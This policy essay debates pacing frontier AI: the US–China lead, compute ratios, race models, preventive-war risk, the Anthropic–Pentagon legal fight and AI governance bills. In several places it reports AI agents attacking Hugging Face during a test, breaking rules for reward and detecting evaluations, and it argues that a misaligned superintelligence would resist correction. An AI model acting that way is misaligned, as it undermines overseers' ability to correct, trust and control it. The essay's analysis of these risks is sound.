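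At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The Institute for Progress breaks the statement into the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks.

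Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved group of agents would do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

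Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that "even an extra year or two" would allow enough progress on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) to greatly reduce the risk.

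Amodei also argues, in Bauschard's paraphrase, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. He writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", both for military reasons and because Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are working to avoid. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he called the argument that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct".

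Amodei wants a year or two, but the American lead is six to nine months. Whether the companies pause or slow down, they can delay by no more than six to nine months in total and still be first. The rest of the time has to come from a longer lead or from slower progress in China. Amodei wants export controls to provide some of it and an agreement with Beijing to provide more.

### How much time the proposals would use

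In November, Amodei again rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states "must not" build AI first. He instead proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has begun trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have estimated how much delay such rules would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of waiting periods, with figures ranging from the delay in fully automating AI research to the longer delay in automating nearly all office work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate the effect of a 15% cap on the compute that companies use to make models more capable.

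| Rule | Estimated delay | Compared with a lead of six to nine months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | Two to four weeks | Uses a small part |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Two to five months | Uses between a quarter and most of it |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | About a year | Exceeds it |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and all come from one group. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Still, based on these estimates, the United States seems able to adopt Amodei's waiting period alone without losing first place, but it probably could not do the same with anything much stronger.

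A discussion on the forum LessWrong reached a similar conclusion using a different measurement. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argued that American laboratories could stop for a month with little danger of losing their lead. Another user noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An American model had first passed that score exactly six months earlier.

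Lifland thinks all of this is too little, because learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years, longer than any lead the United States could plausibly have. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, he would follow Amodei's rule as a last resort and have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing.

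The two sides disagree about how long alignment will take. If a year of extra work is enough, a nine-month lead provides most of it. If the work takes ten years, even the 24 months at the top of Anthropic's target would make little difference. Nobody has a reliable estimate, and a company whose business depends on continuing to develop AI has an obvious reason to prefer a short one.

### Whether slowing down would slow China too

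The rule that a country can slow down only by the length of its lead assumes that China would carry on at the same speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, dispute this. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, staff and data, and what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the same reason for starting with domestic limits before there is a treaty.

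Suppose American laboratories are seven and a half months ahead of Chinese ones and would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months. If they halve their speed, they will take 24 months. Chinese laboratories, which are 19.5 months away at their current speed, would get there first if that speed didn't change. But if 40% of their speed depends on American progress, they would slow by a fifth and need a little over 24 months. The American laboratories would then gain a year, which is more than their original lead, and still finish slightly ahead.

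The 40% figure is invented. *America First*, an essay arguing that the United States should pace its AI development alone, calls its own argument speculation and asks for someone to measure how much of each foreign release depends on American models. It also suggests that companies could slow public releases of new capabilities while continuing to advance internally. This would protect the lead but do little for safety, because models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test. It would also widen the gap between what a few companies have and what everyone else knows about, which is what people who fear concentration object to.

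### The reply that pacing helps China

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with President Trump, who answered Amodei's September essay by posting that whoever wins AI wins. In Leavy's view, a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan threatens both, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is public. China already leads in open-weight models, and its Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months.

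The point about withdrawal is right, and Amodei's plan would be hard to apply to open models at the frontier. But downloads measure how widely people use a model, and most users would choose a free model well behind the frontier. American companies could publish more of these models without training their best systems any faster.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. That is a good answer to the claim that testing requirements would give China the lead. The estimate doesn't cover pacing, which is meant to slow companies down by much more.

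Dave Karpf, who studies the political essays of technology executives, makes a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that a commercial race among a few unregulated companies is dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and he doesn't think its chief executive should decide how fast everyone else may develop AI. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the proposal, which makes it harder to explain as a trick to preserve Anthropic's position. But their support doesn't settle who should set the pace, since they run AI companies too.

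The same industry has used fear of China when it wanted to go faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had cited the prospect of Chinese domination to argue against safety regulation.

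### Spending compute instead of months

Parrack thinks the debate has focused on America's lead in models when it should focus on its lead in compute. The model lead is a few months, and a slowdown could use it up. The compute lead is about nine to one and would take China years to close. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its compute, while continuing to sell and use AI.

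On Parrack's estimates, a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's compute and equally good models does research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. The American laboratory could match its rival's speed by using as much compute as the rival has, 29% of its own, and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers. If it used twice the rival's compute, or 57% of its own, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast as the rival, and its lead would still grow.

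Parrack makes a similar calculation for the United States and China. If China put half its compute into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI workers. If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would still be 15.

Pacing might also slow a company less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that it had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A company that avoided such accidents could finish as early as one that rushed. That is plausible for accidents on this scale, although nobody knows how many a slower company would have avoided.

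Parrack lists the argument's weak points as objections. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies remained separate, or export controls might fail. The square-root rule gives a rough idea of how serious each would be. For the pooled case, the table assumes the leading American laboratory has 15% of all American compute. For failed controls, it assumes the national ratio falls from nine to four and the ratio between laboratories falls in proportion.

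| Situation | American laboratory's compute, relative to its rival | Its research speed, relative to its rival | Share of its compute needed to keep level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 29% |
| Export controls fail | 1.6 | 1.2 | 64% |
| China pools everything | 1.35 | 1.2 | 74% |

Either change alone would leave some room for pacing, though much less. If both happened, the pooled Chinese project would have about 1.7 times the compute of the leading American laboratory, and the United States could keep up only by pooling too. Pooling everything would be painful for China, which would have to take chips away from every other company and get Huawei's chips to work with Nvidia's. The obstacle in the United States is legal. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination between companies would need government support.

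The most serious objection is that the lead could be stolen. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, describes how the cybersecurity startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A state's hackers could presumably do better. If they stole a model that could do AI research by itself, the United States would lose its months-long lead just when the companies had planned to use it for safety work. Harjas concludes that the laboratories should not push the frontier until they can protect what they build, and Parrack likewise wants to use the time gained from pacing to secure the laboratories. A thief would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model on, so the American compute advantage would survive.

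If American research ran 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, as Parrack's figures suggest, the American lead should grow by almost 11 months every year, but it hasn't. Either the estimate is too high, or Chinese laboratories are keeping up by using what they get from American ones. If copying were the whole explanation, it would account for nearly half of China's progress. Slowing American research would then look safer, because it would slow China too, and better security and limits on distillation would be worth more than another round of chip controls.

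### Why a close race makes companies careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives the standard mathematical model of careless racing. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

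If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the follower can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower gets almost *s* − *Δ* by undercutting it and *s*(1 − *e*) by accepting defeat. The follower therefore does better by undercutting whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*.

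| Lead (*Δ*) | Chance of disaster with full enmity (*e* = 1) | Chance of disaster with half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A larger lead always makes the leader safer, which is the lead view's claim in its simplest form. But halving the enmity has exactly the same effect as doubling the lead, so a policy that doubled both the American lead and the enmity between the two countries would not improve safety. Supporters of export controls rarely account for this increase in enmity.

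Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase with more teams, and that it increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In one example, two teams with full enmity have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows any capability, even its own, but averages two thirds if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that find they are close together cut safety to almost nothing. The danger shrinks when differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by taking risks. Nobody can convert the model's units into months of real progress, so we can use it to judge whether a lead raises or lowers the danger, but not by how much.

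It also ignores what the losing teams do after one team wins, whereas a Chinese laboratory six months behind would presumably go on to build the same dangerous system six months later. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), is closer to a contest between states. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), it combines the dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which each state weighs military power against the risk of catastrophe, with the uncertainty and first-mover rewards of a patent race.

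In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. People playing a game for small stakes are weak evidence about governments, but the result fits common sense. It means that a larger lead can make the leader more careful and the follower more reckless.

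Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous the follower's AI is. If each side's system is 90% safe, the chance that at least one fails is 19%. If a wider lead makes the leader's system 99% safe but the follower's only 70% safe, the chance rises to 31%. A larger lead lowers the total risk if the follower gives up, if the follower is so far behind that its accidents stay small, or if the leader can use its own AI to contain those accidents. It raises the total risk if a desperate follower can still build something catastrophic.

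### Two games with different endings

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think this is a mistake when the prize is superintelligence. They call that race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. These are their illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first in each pair.

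| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Changing one number, the payoff from racing alone, from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

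In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that China will. In the trust dilemma, it should hold back if it is confident enough that China will too. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one in nine.

The threshold is that low because of the payoffs chosen. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that being at a rival's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state, but a payoff of 0, just below the 1 for mutual racing, hardly reflects that. If the payoff for being left behind were −50, the United States would need to be about 86% sure that China would hold back. Mutual restraint would still be the best outcome for both, but without a way to check on each other they would probably race anyway.

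Reasonable leaders could decide to build a superintelligence even if they thought they might lose control of it. For example, American officials might believe there is a 10% chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence if they don't, which they think would be just as bad for them. They would then build it, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections or intelligence lowered their estimate for China below 10%, they would hold back.

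Which of the two games applies therefore depends on whether winning alone is worth a 2 or a 12, and that depends mainly on whether the winner would control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should consider the chance of losing control high, because AI can only give one state such an advantage by improving extremely fast, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. They don't estimate that chance themselves.

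In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat loss of control as the danger that older studies of arms races leave out. Developers reward an AI for what it does without seeing why it does it, so a system can behave well in training and differently afterward. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a case of AI knowingly breaking rules to get a reward, and note that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. They expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to resist correction, because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off.

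In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. These are guesses by people with no special training in forecasting. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence, but they show only that current systems break rules. They don't show whether a year of careful work would fix the problem, which the argument for holding a lead depends on.

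The first of the three risks in the title is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and a country that starts one may give its rival a reason to try harder. The risk of losing is a reason not to provoke China if it is not racing, but a reason to stay ahead if it already is.

### Attack before the race is over

The remaining risk is war, because a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack while it still can. According to Katzke and Futerman, a country can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of being attacked only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, it can keep the project secret, or its rivals think they might win. The United States cannot count on ignorance or secrecy, because its AI executives publish essays about military superiority and anyone with satellite images can find its data centers.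 That leaves a close race, in which the models predict that laboratories will neglect safety. A lead wide enough to allow careful work might also provoke an attack.

Katzke and Futerman imagine that a government hoping to keep the war limited might target data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional strikes instead of nuclear weapons. It would have to act before the superintelligence was finished.

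Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's superintelligence project. Most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might fail to stop the project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like a software business. History mostly supports these doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

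A potential attacker also has reason to hold back. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 30% chance of the United States gaining a decisive advantage, and thought a strike had a one in three chance of preventing it. Attacking would reduce the danger by 10 percentage points, but it would mean a war with a nuclear power that might otherwise never happen. It would make sense only to leaders who were nearly certain that the United States would gain such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues think leaders could become that certain if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

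A rival theory holds that a big lead keeps the peace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that dropping safety rules makes a country safer, traces this theory to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He argued that a much stronger state doesn't need to fight and a much weaker one would be foolish to. This may be true once a lead is established, but the danger of preventive war comes earlier, while the weaker side can still hope to stop the other from pulling ahead.

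Such fears are most likely to matter in Taiwan, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of a conflict there. A war would cut Chinese companies off from the foreign data centers they rent, but it would hurt the United States more, because American companies buy most of Taiwan's advanced chips.

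AI could make any crisis over Taiwan harder to manage. Governments can count missiles, but they have no good way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might expect to win. Rendall and colleagues add that a state losing ground might automate its decisions to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. These dangers could arise without superintelligence, and even if governments are wrong about who is ahead.

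The present lead has caused none of this. The United States has been some months ahead of China in models and much further ahead in compute, and China has responded with industrial policy. The argument for expecting an attack applies to a lead that Chinese leaders believe is about to become permanent. Amodei comes close to promising such a lead with his phrase "eternal 1991".

### What China is trying to do

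Much of the argument for racing assumes that China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence. The government's stated plans are consistent with that conclusion. Its "AI Plus" program of August 2025 is mostly about adoption and sets a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he is aiming for human-level general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his company was working toward superintelligence. These companies have far less compute than their American competitors. Nobody has found a Chinese data center large enough for a national crash program, and a government would find it harder to hide one than to hide its intentions. But Chinese leaders could change their minds,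 and companies with experienced staff and nearly current models would then give them a quick start.

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how China views an American lead. In it, he asked Washington to slow AI development, but also to stop selling China powerful chips and to close off its access to data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. The ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were White House policy.

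The state newspaper Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers, who made the same objection more carefully. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei is openly trying to widen the American lead even though he accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

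A state newspaper chooses whom to quote, so these comments reflect the official line more than private opinion. Xiang's complaint is still a problem for Amodei. A country has little to gain from slowing down at the request of a rival that means to stay ahead, unless the rival offers something in return or the danger is frightening enough by itself. Amodei could reply that China has no reason to bargain with a country it is about to overtake. Anthropic's expectation that a secure lead would persuade Beijing to negotiate depends on this reply, and Beijing's first public response did not support it.

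U.S. and Chinese officials have nevertheless begun to talk. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps toward a hotline on which the two governments could report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed the steps in his November essay, where he again called for maintaining export controls.

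## Whether a democracy can restrain whoever holds its lead

The case for a democratic lead depends on voters, courts and legislatures being able to stop the people who hold it, whether they run a company or a government. Otherwise a democracy could win the race and end up with the kind of rule it was trying to keep out. The first serious test in the United States came in 2026, when Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) disagreed over who sets the limits on military AI.

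### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's contract terms were looser than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

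In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that surveillance law has fallen behind, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thinks democracies may come to need them, but that current models are too unreliable, and he offered to help make the models more reliable.

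The Pentagon held that the government decides how its military fights. At a meeting on February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave Anthropic three days. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the department shut a supplier out of its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

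Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, and the Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal. The formal letter in March was narrower. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it applied only where customers used Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts.

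Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons. Michael objected that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and parameters. He also cited an executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked these questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

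Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a danger, and told the company "we are very close here". She left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

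A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The second designation, made under a 2018 procurement law, was still in force. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under that law.

The appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges' statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it couldn't switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military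 can't keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law's list of verbs, which includes "sabotage", as aimed at people who act by deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different statutes, but they disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

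On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objected that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

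Congress could settle the question without waiting for the courts. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that next year's defense bill contained language forbidding the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### Who had power over whom

People who fear the state can find support in this case. The president cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government within a day of its refusal, and the four-page memorandum giving the reasons came later. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals court turned a protection against foreign espionage into a tool for coercing suppliers. CCIA represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but Henderson's dissent raises much the same concern. The Pentagon punished Anthropic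 for withholding permission to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing, though neither court found that the military had used AI for either purpose.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers described a different danger to the appeals court in May, a "very real prospect of new red lines". This is a reasonable worry for an army that plans operations with a model its supplier retrains every few months. Anthropic is unelected, and Konwinski's complaint about laboratories that assume a decision is theirs to make applies here too, even if one likes the decision.

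Anthropic had little power over the state. It couldn't enforce its own limits, and the Pentagon had a deal with a competitor within hours. The refusal did the government little harm because several companies make good models. People who fear concentrated AI usually ask for competition. In this case competition prevented one company from overriding the government, but it also made the company's moral objection ineffective. Similarly, General Xu's refusal in Beijing in 1989 failed because other commanders were available. If every frontier laboratory had refused together, the limits might have survived, but a few executives would then have been dictating terms to an elected government.

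Those who want democracies to lead can point to the courts. A company sued its government during a war, won one case and lost another, and went on selling its products, whereas no Chinese laboratory could do the same to the People's Liberation Army.

The courts were slow, though. Lin's ruling came six months after the first designation, about as long as the American lead in models. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI in an active conflict. The cases concern procurement and free speech, so whichever side wins, no court will have decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. If existing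 law allows such surveillance, only Congress can forbid it.

### Control inside the companies

Amodei thinks AI companies need more separation of powers than other firms, and gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. When the company filed to go public on October 26, Fortune described its voting structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share, which they hold through a separate company, so they would win even if every outside shareholder voted against them.

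The trustees are therefore best placed to stop Amodei if the other founders support him, because they can elect directors who would dismiss him. That power is legally binding and has no end date, but Fortune notes that it can be amended. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees have not yet publicly overruled management, so there is no public example of the check working when management resists.

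The founders can keep their voting power even after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. This protects the company from investors who might want it to cut safety work, or to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep the revenue, but it also protects the founders from anyone who thinks they are making a mistake.

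OpenAI has tried a different arrangement, in which a nonprofit board controlled the company. This was tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out resigned. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but lacked the support of staff and investors, whose shares would have been worth far less without him.

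In October 2025, OpenAI restructured into a more conventional company. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept only about 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove all the directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated these terms before allowing the restructuring, so elected officials outside the company can sue it for breaking them. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside enforcer. The weakness at OpenAI is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company it controls.

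In theory, both arrangements can restrain a chief executive, but neither gives the public a vote or limits what a government does with a model after buying it.

### Who decides to build it

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks that arrangements of this kind leave out the main decision. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build a technology designed to replace human labor, and that Amodei has answered this for everyone else. Lovely quotes a September CBS interview in which Amodei, asked whether he would give his technology to the government, said that one government could abuse it as easily as one company. He preferred joint oversight by several elected governments, which would take "the work of years". But he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, which would be long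 before that oversight was in place.

Democracies seldom vote on a technology in advance, but they can. Austria held a referendum in 1978 on whether to open a nuclear power station it had already built. A majority of 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. Someone who wants democracies to stay ahead in AI can fairly say that AI is different, because an American referendum wouldn't stop development in China. This is a reason to keep building, but it doesn't explain why executives, rather than Congress, should set the terms.

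Lovely was responding to a quarrel that began on November 25. Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic think humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere were pushing back. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

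In his reply, Amodei distinguished between AI that governs a society and AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" as marketing while building the same products as everyone else. The charge seems fair, since every leading laboratory sells systems that act with less and less supervision.

His distinction is harder to apply inside a government. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, only automated a task. Software compared people's welfare payments with an average of their annual income and issued demands for repayment of any difference. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Although ministers remained in charge throughout, people who received the demands had trouble finding an official who could explain or correct them.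 A democracy could automate thousands of tasks like this one, each defensible on its own, without deciding to let AI govern.

### Rules for companies and rules for the state

Most of the measures Washington is considering would restrain AI companies, and very few would restrain the government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is voluntary. Under it, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

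Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

| Measure | Who could stop whom | Whether it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Auditors could find problems, but nobody could force a company to fix them | No |
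| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but the act sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A company would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government could place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |
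| Amodei's civil-liberties safeguards | Courts and legislatures could stop autonomous weapons, and agencies could no longer buy bulk data on Americans | Proposals in an essay |

A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to a secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. That looks riskier after the Pentagon dispute, because a president who wanted to punish a laboratory could press the regulator to block its next model instead of having to stretch a procurement law. Amodei wants to limit the blocking power to four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and to add protections against political favoritism. A more independent regulator would be another protection, but in recent years the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

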